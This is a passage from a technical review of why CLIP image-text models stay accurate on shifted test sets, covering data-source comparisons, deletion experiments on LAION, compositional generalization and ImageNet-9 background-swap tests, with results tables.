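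The ImageNet-Captions pictures also came from Flickr, so the website itself cannot explain the difference. The collections differ in which photographs they contain. ImageNet's builders gathered pictures to illustrate particular classes, while YFCC contains whatever people uploaded with an English title or description. Fang and colleagues concluded that language affects robustness only indirectly. Captions remove the need to label every picture consistently, which makes it practical to train on a much more varied collection.

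Shi and colleagues showed that how far the YFCC models sit above the line also depends on using ImageNet as the standard test. The experiment is still informative about captions because the relevant comparison is between two models trained on the same YFCC pictures.

### Captions as a rival explanation

Captions could plausibly matter for backgrounds in particular, because a caption can mention the grass as well as the bear, which encourages the model to represent them separately. Training on class labels rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether it is in the animal or the background. If this difference is important, training on captions would reduce a model's use of context even when the images stayed the same.

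Later comparisons suggest that the effect of captions depends on the source of the pictures. Feuer and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same web pictures, creating labels for the classifiers by searching the captions for class names. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP when trained on pictures from LAION or from Conceptual Captions, another collection of web images with text, but they were always less robust when trained on YFCC.

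In a second set of experiments, Feuer and colleagues restricted the test to 100 ImageNet classes so that both CLIP and a classifier could reach high accuracy. Trained on 713,000 pictures from ImageNet, LAION and the human-labeled collection OpenImages, the classifier scored 83.3% on the standard test and averaged 54.6% on four shifted tests, compared with 53.0% and 29.6% for CLIP. When they instead combined the ImageNet pictures with 3.9 million from YFCC, most of them showing classes outside the 100, CLIP rose to 69.8% and 32.7% while the classifier fell to 55.3% and 17.9%. CLIP-style training can use pictures of things that are not in the test, but the classifier, which has a fixed list of answers, did worse with them. The shifted tests did not include ObjectNet, so these results provide little evidence about backgrounds.

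Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone. They trained both from scratch with the same backbone on the same 10 million web images, then fitted a simple classifier to each model's embeddings. Accuracy was almost equal on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%). CLIP was much better at telling similar things apart, such as car models (74.7% and 54.1%). ImageNetV2 differs only mildly from ImageNet, and training the final classifier on ImageNet pictures tends to reduce differences in robustness, so this comparison could miss an effect of language on accuracy in unusual settings.

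Their analysis of the embeddings gives some reason to think there is one. Liu and colleagues examined pairs of images that one model embedded close together and the other far apart. CLIP grouped pictures by the type of object or by text in the image, even when the style or context varied, while DINO responded more to colors and styles. The pairs were chosen as extreme cases of disagreement, so they don't show how often the difference would change an answer. The study is also small by current standards. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) repeats the design at a much larger scale, training image-only models and CLIP on the same 2 billion web samples, but tests them on questions about images and on standard benchmarks.

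### Six web sources and their mixtures

Fang and colleagues compared only two collections. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six web sources. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 backbone on each source, varying the number of images and the length of training to draw a line for each source.

| Source | Where the pictures and text come from | Pairs | Shifted tests on which it stood out |
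|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | None |
| LAION | Web pages, with the text that describes each image | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages, with the text that describes each image | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs without people | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | A stock-photo site | 15 million | ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R |
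| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | None |

On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave practically the same line. On the other tests the lines differed in height and slope, and no source was best on all of them. The carefully selected Wikipedia pictures did no better than sources with little filtering. Each source therefore helps with particular kinds of change rather than making models robust to unfamiliar pictures in general.

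Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two sources of training data did not combine their strengths, which suggests that the benefit does not come from having seen a kind of picture at least once. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the lines for the two sources. Training on all 30 million pairs produced almost the same line, so the loss did not come from leaving out half of each source. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the predictions of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same line as training a single model on the mixture.

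They explained this with a simplified model of two classes and a linear classifier. Call the direction that separates the classes in the training source *θ*, and the directions that separate them in the standard and shifted tests *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. Let *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ measure how cleanly the classes separate in each test. With enough images, every model trained on that source lies on a line through the point of random guessing, on the probit scale, and its slope is

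slope = (cos(*θ*₂, *θ*) × *ρ*₂) / (cos(*θ*₁, *θ*) × *ρ*₁).

The cosines measure how well the training source agrees with each test, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. The number of images and the training method change both accuracies in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. More images from one source therefore make a model more accurate without changing its line.

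Pooling two sources gives a training direction that is the weighted average of their directions. Suppose the two tests are equally hard and the two sources' directions are equally long. Source A's agreement is 0.8 with the standard test and 0.4 with the shifted test, so its slope is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Source B's agreements are 0.6 and 0.54, so its slope is 0.9. An equal mixture has average agreements of 0.70 and 0.47, so its slope is 0.47/0.70 = 0.67. This is well below B's slope, even though the mixture includes everything in source B.

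The polar bear example behaves the same way. If equal numbers of bears on grass come from a source where 95 of 100 are brown and a source where 60 of 100 are brown, 77.5% of the pooled bears are brown. Grass then adds ln(77.5/22.5) = 1.24 to the log-odds of brown bear, between the 2.94 and 0.41 of the two sources. The dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found is therefore what broader coverage predicts if the proportions of the pairings matter. It fits less well with the idea that a pairing only has to appear somewhere in the data. Their main plots of mixtures cover artistic renditions and sketches, where the sources differ most, so applying the result to backgrounds is an inference.

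The models in these experiments are weak because they were trained on at most 30 million pairs. Nguyen and colleagues expect the trend lines to hold at larger scale, noting that CLIP models trained on 15 million samples or fewer have followed the same trend as OpenAI's models. Feuer and colleagues' warning about extrapolating from weak models applies here, though less strongly, since the method is the same at both scales.

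### Variety and filtering under a fixed recipe

Images from different websites differ in many ways at once. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied only the range of visual styles, keeping the CLIP recipe and the approximate number of images constant. They started with mostly natural photographs and tested the models on sketches of classes that had never appeared as sketches in the training data.

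With training on natural photographs alone, accuracy on these sketches was 19.5%. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%, and also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other styles therefore accounted for a little over 40% of the total gain, so some of what the model learned from them carried over to a style it had not seen. However, doodles and clip art resemble sketches more than photographs do, and some added styles helped much more than others.

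Partial coverage could even reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of other classes from the list of possible answers, accuracy on the tested classes dropped from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut, assuming that any sketch showed one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they instead added sketches of things that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Similarly, adding many pictures of a few animals on grass might lead a model to treat grass as evidence for those animals and against all others.

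Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles. The classifiers improved with variety too, but CLIP was consistently better, possibly because of richer captions, though they did not test that explanation separately.

Filtering is another way to change the data while keeping the source. LAION's creators dropped any image and caption whose similarity, according to an existing CLIP model, was below 0.3. In their simplified setting, Nguyen and colleagues proved that favoring examples that agree with a more robust model makes the new model more robust. But a strict filter also narrows the range of pictures. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built training sets of the same size from LAION pictures with stricter and looser filters. Looser filters left more variety within each class, and the resulting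 models' accuracy depended less on how common each class was. This differs from coping with an unfamiliar background, so the result shows only that a filter can affect variety and the balance between classes at the same time.

Model architecture may matter more than most of these studies suggest. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces the usual transformer backbone with Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence and carries information forward. Trained on 12 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, its best version averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points more than the best transformer. On ImageNet-O, which tests objects outside ImageNet's usual classes, two versions also beat a CLIP model trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs. *CLIMP* takes this as evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. But the 2-point average gain is not adjusted for standard accuracy, and a win on one specialized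 test is weak evidence about backgrounds.

### Pretrained models and wildlife cameras

The most direct test of new backgrounds in these experiments uses iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining lifted models to a different line on this collection. Each camera stays in one place, so a new camera brings a new background. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on various collections, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 129,809 iWildCam pictures covering 182 species. They compared performance on pictures from the same cameras on other days with performance on pictures from new cameras.

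The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Pretraining on only 25,000 ImageNet pictures made models noticeably more robust than training on the camera pictures alone, while pretraining on 5,000 gave no clear benefit. This is consistent with the finding that a larger training set leaves a model on its line, because the additional images here come from outside the camera pictures.

The content of the pretraining images made little difference. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 object classes gave the same line as pretraining on its 400 animal classes, although the task involves only animals. Ramanujan and colleagues had expected iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species, to help, but it was no better than an equal number of ImageNet pictures. More variety within each class had no effect either. If pretraining helped by showing models animals in natural settings, iNaturalist and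 the animal classes should have had an advantage.

Ramanujan and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, 15 million from LAION, and OpenAI's 400 million. All fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet, and changing CLIP's data source only moved them along it. The researchers describe this result as preliminary.

CLIP's lack of an advantage on camera-trap photographs suggests that its large advantage on the ImageNet variants is partly an advantage on pictures like those on the web. Camera-trap photographs are often dark or show an animal half out of the frame, unlike most web pictures. If CLIP had learned to ignore backgrounds of every kind, we would expect it to keep some of its advantage when the background comes from a new camera. Broader training data explains the result more naturally, since few web collections would contain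 many scenes of this kind.

However, fine-tuning may have removed an advantage that CLIP had at the start. Some species appear mainly at certain cameras, so a network trained on these pictures has a strong shortcut and can learn to use the scene again. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when its final step was trained on ImageNet pictures, and here the whole network could change. New cameras also bring new angles, distances and lighting. Testing zero-shot CLIP on the same pictures would avoid the effects of fine-tuning, but its score would be hard to compare with those of models trained on the 182 species. The result is therefore evidence against a reduction in context use that survives further training, but weaker evidence about the model before fine-tuning.

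### Three ways a data source could act

According to the controlled experiments, the main reason CLIP lies above the ImageNet line is the source of its training images. Changing the images from ImageNet to YFCC shifted the position of models whose first stage of training used no captions. The effects of captions and the training objective were smaller or changed direction depending on the image source.

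This does not show that broader coverage is the mechanism, because changing the source changes many things about the pictures. RedCaps gave the best line on ObjectNet, and each of the three explanations can account for that. The broader-coverage explanation is that Reddit users often photograph their own belongings at home, so the collection may contain many of the same pairings as ObjectNet, such as a frying pan on a bed.

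The same photographs could also have lowered the model's use of context in general, as randomized backgrounds did for Xiao and colleagues' network. Kempf and colleagues similarly found a gain on sketches without any sketches in the added data, though that result concerns style. The data source would then improve performance on unfamiliar backgrounds by reducing context use, so evidence that the data matters cannot count against the context explanation.

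RedCaps might also teach the model more about household objects. Amateur photographs show them from odd angles, worn, or partly hidden, which would make the object evidence stronger on ObjectNet. Stronger object evidence should normally move a model along the line, but ImageNet shows many objects from familiar angles, so learning to recognize them from unfamiliar ones would raise the ObjectNet score considerably and barely change the ImageNet score. The model would then rise above the line without any change in how it treats backgrounds.

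Nguyen and colleagues compared whole datasets and did not count how often each object appears in each setting, so their results cannot separate these possibilities. Separating them requires an experiment that controls which objects appear in which settings and leaves each object's other pictures in place.

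## Experiments that withhold what the test will ask for

Researchers have come closest to such an experiment by deleting selected pictures from a training set and training a new CLIP model on the rest. They use public collections, mainly LAION, because OpenAI's data is private. How much accuracy the new model loses depends heavily on which pictures they delete.

### Deleting the closest matches

High accuracy on a test is weak evidence of robustness if the training data contains pictures almost identical to those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such matches in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1, by comparing their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch had a near-copy among LAION's 400 million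 pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with an almost identical training picture.

This correlation could arise without memorization, since typical, easily recognized sketches probably have more lookalikes on the web than odd ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained the model on filtered data. They removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test picture, they then found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. If the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION picture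 with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6. The remaining collection was still very large, but it was no closer to any test picture than ImageNet is.

Each row of the table describes a separate training run that left out the closest matches to one test. The accuracies are for that test, in percent.

| Test | LAION pictures deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Sketch | 8.34 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
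| ImageNet-R | 5.74 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |

Accuracy fell by more than half a point only on the two tests made of artwork. Deleting the closest matches to all the tests at once removed 12.4 million pictures, about 6% of the collection. Accuracy fell to 44.1% on ImageNet Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R but stayed at 44.4% on ObjectNet.

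After the deletions, the model still scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, while ordinary ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%. Near-copies therefore account for about 5 points of the original lead of roughly 36 points.

The ObjectNet row is the most informative about backgrounds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted only about one picture in 750 for this test, because LAION's pictures are hardly closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet's are. CLIP's ability to recognize household objects in odd places does not come from training on nearly identical photographs.

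This deletion could still leave examples of the unusual pairings in the training data. Suppose the test shows a frying pan on a bed. A LAION photograph of a different pan on a different bed, taken from another angle, could easily be less similar to it than an ImageNet photograph of a nearly identical pan on a stove, and would then stay in the training data. The similarity measure makes this more likely because it comes from a CLIP model. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP tends to group pictures by the type of object even when the context varies, so the measure is poorly suited to finding pictures with matching backgrounds.

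### Deleting a whole style

Even for sketches, deleting the closest matches left most of the relevant material in place. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), members of the same group measured how much remained. They labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures keep the fine texture of a photograph, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them to accept a picture only at high confidence, so that about 98% of the accepted pictures in a validation sample had the right label.

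By this cautious count, at least 7.9% of the LAION pictures (about 16 million) are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The earlier experiment removed the closest matches to any of the tests, but its collection still contained about 11 million renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained a CLIP model on 57 million natural pictures from LAION. For comparison, they trained the same model on 57 million random LAION pictures and on mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the natural pictures. They also removed mislabeled pictures from the tests, since several tests meant to contain artistic pictures included photographs, and vice versa. The table gives average accuracies on the cleaned tests, in percent.

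| Training set of 57 million pictures | Five tests of natural pictures | Seven tests of renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half. The proportion lost hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so adding natural pictures did not make up for the missing style. The model's effective robustness on renditions fell close to that of ImageNet models. The real loss may be slightly larger, because the classifier was right only about 95% of the time on a second sample, so up to 3 million pictures of other kinds may have remained in the "natural" set.

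The results on natural pictures are more relevant to unusual settings. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 taken together, the model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Whatever helps CLIP with objects in odd places must therefore come mainly from photographs, not from the web's drawings and paintings.

### Why the two deletions give different answers

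The first deletion removed the training sketches of dogs that most resembled the test sketches, but left less similar sketches of dogs, sketches of cats and horses, and millions of photographs of dogs. A model could learn from these how a sketch represents an animal and apply that to a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in their first study but could not test it. The second deletion left hardly any sketches of anything, so the model had little opportunity to learn how sketches differ from photographs.

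Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs some experience of the test pictures' style but not close copies of the pictures. Neither tests coverage of pairings, the case that matters most for the broader coverage explanation. If the test picture showed a polar bear on grass, deleting near-copies would be like deleting the photographs that most resemble it, and deleting a style would be like deleting every picture with grass in it. Testing coverage of pairings would require deleting the pictures of polar bears on grass while keeping the other pictures of polar bears and of grass.

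The comparison between style and background is also limited because turning a photograph into a sketch changes the object itself, removing its fur, color and shading. A model that has never seen sketches gets less evidence from the object, which may explain much of its lost accuracy. Putting a polar bear on grass leaves the bear unchanged. Deleting every picture of grass from the training data might even help with such a test picture, because the model would have no reason to associate grass with brown bears. Deleting only the polar bears on grass would strengthen that association.

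### Withholding combinations of object and style

Kempf and colleagues, some of whose results on sketches appeared in the previous section, withheld this kind of combination for styles. They used DomainNet, which contains pictures of 345 object classes in several styles. They tested each model on pictures of 15 classes, including banana, lion, penguin and tractor, in one target style. The model had to choose among all 345 class names. The training data always included photographs of every class, and its size stayed about the same for each target style.

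The rest of the training data varied by condition. In the "leave-out-domain" condition, the training data covered all the classes in the other artistic styles but included nothing in the target style. The "compositional" condition added the other 330 classes in the target style, so only the 15 tested classes in that style were missing. To get an upper bound on accuracy, Kempf and colleagues added those too. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs.

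| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Other styles added, target style absent | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Target style also added for the other 330 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Target style also added for the 15 tested classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

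Adding other styles to the training data closed about the same share of the gap to the ceiling for clip art as for sketches. It made no difference for paintings, which already look enough like photographs for the model to name a third of them correctly. In every style, models trained on the tested combinations did considerably better than those that were not.

The experiment in the third row is the closest published analogue of a missing object-background pairing. Seeing 330 other classes in the target style gave practically no benefit in any style, and doodles showed the same kind of drop as sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a shortcut caused the drop. To test this, they gradually reduced the number of possible answers that the model had seen as sketches, while keeping sketches of things that were not possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes generally rose. Ordinary classifiers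 had the same weakness.

The model in the third row got 50.7% of the doodles right for the classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% for the 15 classes it had not, so what it had learned about doodles did not carry over to new objects. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them used a style-specific term such as "doodle" that might have encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate category. Neutral captions made the final embeddings of doodles more similar to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%.

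Kempf and colleagues then identified the neurons that contributed most to each prediction and the connections between them. The networks of neurons used for doodles had an average similarity of 0.218 to those used for other styles, compared with 0.268 between the other styles. They concluded that a model can only apply what it knows about an object in a new style if it processes both styles in largely the same way. The difference is small and doodles are an extreme case, so the evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. If this mechanism is right, we should expect better transfer to a photograph of a polar bear on grass than to doodles, because the photograph needs no new way of processing the bear.

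To see how many examples a model needs, the researchers returned between 5% and 80% of the withheld pictures to the training data. For every style except doodles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures returned. If a combination only had to appear somewhere in the data, accuracy would have jumped after the first few examples.

Most of these models learned from about half a million pictures, so larger collections might produce different results. With 12 million web pictures as the base, accuracy on sketches was 48.3% without extra styles, 51.2% with the other styles, and 51.7% with sketches of the other 330 classes as well. Adding those sketches no longer reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clip art pictures already in the web collection, which would have made the experiment less controlled. They also suggest that CLIP may have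 lost so little accuracy when Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted near-copies because it can recombine objects and styles, but acknowledge that other factors might be responsible.

### Object pairs that never appear in the training data

Researchers can look up which combinations are missing from a training set and test existing models on those, instead of deleting pictures and retraining. This lets them study models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, did this for combinations of objects. They used two retrieval tests, in which a model must find the picture that matches a caption or the caption that matches a picture.

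They began with 945 object nouns from the test captions. An object counted as present in a training example if the caption named it and an automatic tagging program found it in the picture. They then selected the test examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the test examples in which the model had to find a picture, and 89% to 98% of those in which it had to find a caption, depending on the training set.

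CLIP models retrieved images about as well for new combinations of objects as for known ones, and retrieved captions slightly less well for the new combinations. This held across various backbones and training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. How often each object appeared in training predicted how well a model would do. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies using their geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product. If one object was seen a million times and the other 100 times, the mean is 10,000, the same as if both were seen 10,000 times. They concluded that rare objects limit performance on new combinations, and that CLIP learns to represent objects separately even though they often appear together.

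This is good evidence against the strictest version of coverage, in which a model can only handle pairings that it has seen. It doesn't show that the model ignores context. In a retrieval test, the caption usually mentions all the objects, so each one helps the model find the right picture. In classification, only one object is the right answer, and the others may suggest a wrong one. A model could represent a polar bear and grass separately, easily find a picture for the caption "a polar bear on grass", and still lean towards "brown bear" when asked to name the animal.

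The count of new combinations also has gaps. A picture with three or more objects counts as new if the full set never appeared together in training, even if the model saw every pair. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their finding to extend to combinations of foreground and background, but they did not test this because, they say, such combinations are hard to identify automatically in the training data.

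### How often two things appear together

A combination can be rare without being absent. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how common each pairing is and found a considerable effect on accuracy. They counted 21,718 words in LAION's 400 million captions and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words:

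PMI(*x*, *y*) = ln( *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*)) ).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that a caption contains the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that it contains both words. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of 2.3 means they do so ten times as often. Dividing by the words' separate probabilities keeps a pair from scoring low merely because one of the words is rare.

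In the polar bear example, when the two classes are equally common, the value *b* of a grass background is the PMI of "brown bear" and "grass" minus the PMI of "polar bear" and "grass". A model that used context exactly according to the statistics of its training data should therefore do worse on pairs with a low PMI, while a model that ignored context should do equally well on all pairs.

Qu and Xie tested this with 200,000 artificial pictures, each showing an ImageNet object together with something else. A language model wrote the captions and an image generator made the pictures. A CLIP model trained on LAION was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The image generator may also draw unusual combinations less well, which would make the object harder to recognize.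 Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic even for rare pairs, and they ran a second test that largely avoids this problem.

In that test, they pasted small pictures of other objects into ImageNet photographs at random positions. The pasted picture took up at most 10% of the original size, and the main object stayed the same. Accuracy was still up to 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main object in LAION's captions. The correlation was lower, at 0.75. Accompanying objects are part of the context, so this is direct evidence that a model trained on 400 million web pictures still uses context, and that how much context helps or hurts depends on the pairings in the training data.

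Qu and Xie also tested four backbones of different sizes, all trained on the same LAION images. The difference between common and rare pairs fell only from 14.8 percentage points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. If larger backbones learned to disregard context, the difference should have shrunk much more. Even this small decrease could come from stronger object evidence, because the difference is measured in percentage points rather than log-odds. The result suggests that making the network larger does little to change how much context matters when the training data stays the same, as the broader coverage explanation predicts.

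Training on varied combinations helped only narrowly. Qu and Xie trained the CLIP model further on ImageNet photographs with other things pasted into them, and the 10-point difference fell to 1 point on new pictures edited in the same way. On the artificial pictures, this training made hardly any difference compared with further training on unedited photographs. The model had apparently learned to disregard pasted patches without becoming less sensitive to context in general. This bears on the question that Xiao and colleagues' randomized backgrounds left open. Varying some contexts in training may not reduce a model's use of all contexts, at least after brief extra training on one kind of edit.

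### Whether more data teaches recombination

The additive formula from the polar bear example is consistent with two seemingly contradictory findings about object combinations. CLIP handles unseen combinations almost as well as familiar ones in one study, but does clearly worse on rare ones in the other. If the model adds the evidence from each part of the picture, it can interpret a combination it has never seen because it has learned the parts. But the context still contributes to the total, so an unusual context lowers the score for the right answer, and the model gets close cases wrong.

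Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied when models learn such an additive structure. In controlled experiments, they varied the number of training pictures, the variety of concepts and the share of possible combinations that appeared in training. Models handled new combinations better when trained on more varied concepts, but not when simply given more pictures. Seeing a larger share of the combinations pushed models towards embeddings that are sums of separate parts, such as one for the object and another for its setting.

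Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can handle all combinations perfectly after seeing only a few. With 100 objects and 100 settings, for example, it has only 200 parts to learn, although there are 10,000 possible combinations. They found that existing CLIP and DINO models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that these models have the structure only in part.

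This gives a more plausible version of the broader coverage explanation. A web collection cannot contain every object in every setting, but it may contain enough combinations for a model to learn objects and settings as separate parts. The gain would then extend to pairings that never appeared in the data. However, a model that learns them separately may still be influenced by the setting. If the part for grass makes the embedding more similar to the text "a photo of a brown bear", grass in the image still makes the model more likely to answer brown bear.

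### What is known about backgrounds in web data

Researchers have measured several properties of LAION, including the share of renditions, how often objects appear and how often words appear together in captions. The variety of backgrounds is harder to measure because captions often don't mention them. In the retrieval study, Wiedemer and colleagues counted far more examples as new combinations when they started from the picture than when they started from the caption. They attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Counts based on captions therefore miss much of the context in the images.

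Tu and colleagues proposed a method for estimating the visual variety of a training set from the images themselves, which would avoid this problem, but they give no counts for LAION or any other collection. They also did not train models on more and less varied backgrounds, so their conjecture that varied backgrounds teach models to give less weight to context remains untested.

Their accuracy curves compare CLIP models on ImageNet pictures that annotators had marked as having an unusual background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pictures all followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data did better than LAION models with the same overall accuracy. As in the earlier experiments, the source of the data mattered but its size did not. However, there are no counts of the backgrounds in either collection, and OpenAI's is private, so nobody can check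 whether its backgrounds are more varied.

None of the experiments described here removed object-background pairings from a web-scale training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method of filtering by style to work for other differences between pictures if researchers can reliably label a small sample, but they expect some differences to be hard to define.

Another obstacle is that strict filtering also discards useful pictures. The filter that was strict enough to be confident that few renditions remained kept only 57 million natural pictures, less than half of the roughly 120 million that a more lenient threshold would have accepted. A similar filter for polar bears on grass would probably discard many other polar bears too, so the new model would see fewer polar bears of any kind and have weaker evidence about the animal itself. A fair comparison would need a second model trained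 after deleting the same number of polar bear pictures at random, so that only the missing pairing could explain a difference between the two models.

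## Tests that replace or remove the background

Changing the test pictures takes much less work than changing the training data. A researcher can cut the object out of a photograph, place it on another background and ask the model to name it again. The object stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the new background or from the editing. This is a counterfactual test, meaning it compares the model's answer with the one it would have given if only the background had been different. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this comparison, because the object's pose and distance usually change along with the background. In the symbols of the polar bear example, swapping the background changes *b* and leaves *s* unchanged.

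### ImageNet-9 and the same-class control

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 for tests of this kind. It sorts 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures for each. A program traced the outline of the objects, and the researchers removed the worst cutouts from the test set by hand. They then made several versions of the pictures, including these:

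| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same-class | Cut out and pasted | From another picture of the same class |
| Random-class | Cut out and pasted | From a picture of a randomly chosen class |
| Next-class | Cut out and pasted | Always from the next class in a fixed order |
| Object only | Cut out | Black |
| Background only | Covered with strips of the background | Unchanged |

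Comparing the original pictures directly with the random-class ones would exaggerate the effect of the background, because pasting also leaves flaws, such as traces of the old background around the object. The same-class pictures share these flaws, but their backgrounds still suit the class. The most accurate ImageNet-trained model in the study correctly classified 96.8% of the originals, 85.4% of the same-class pictures and 77.6% of the random-class pictures. So 11.4 points of the 19.2-point drop from the originals to the random-class pictures are associated with the editing, and the remaining 7.8 points, the background gap, with the change in the kind of background.

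The control could also bias the gap in the other direction, making it understate how much the model uses the background. The nine classes are so broad that a background from the same class may not suit the object. The carnivore class covers 35 kinds of animal, so a same-class swap could put a polar bear on a savannah. Some of the drop in accuracy attributed to editing may then come from the mismatched background.

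Background-only pictures are also flawed, because the covered area reveals the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it never saw a background in training. It still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

### Accuracy on backgrounds alone and the size of the gap

Log-odds help to interpret Xiao and colleagues' finding that more accurate models recognize more backgrounds yet have smaller gaps. The table covers ten networks, five trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on its pictures of the nine classes. Accuracies are in percent. The last column, which does not come from Xiao and colleagues, gives the difference in log-odds between the two accuracies on pasted pictures.

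| Training pictures | Original | Background only | Same-class | Random-class | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 91.0 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| All of ImageNet | 95.6 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 0.62 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 0.37 |
| All of ImageNet | 95.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 0.50 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.8 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 0.52 |
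| Nine classes | 86.7 | 41.5 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Nine classes | 95.7 | 43.6 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 1.06 |
| Nine classes | 96.3 | 43.6 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 1.06 |
| Nine classes | 97.2 | 45.1 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| Nine classes | 97.6 | 45.7 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 1.05 |

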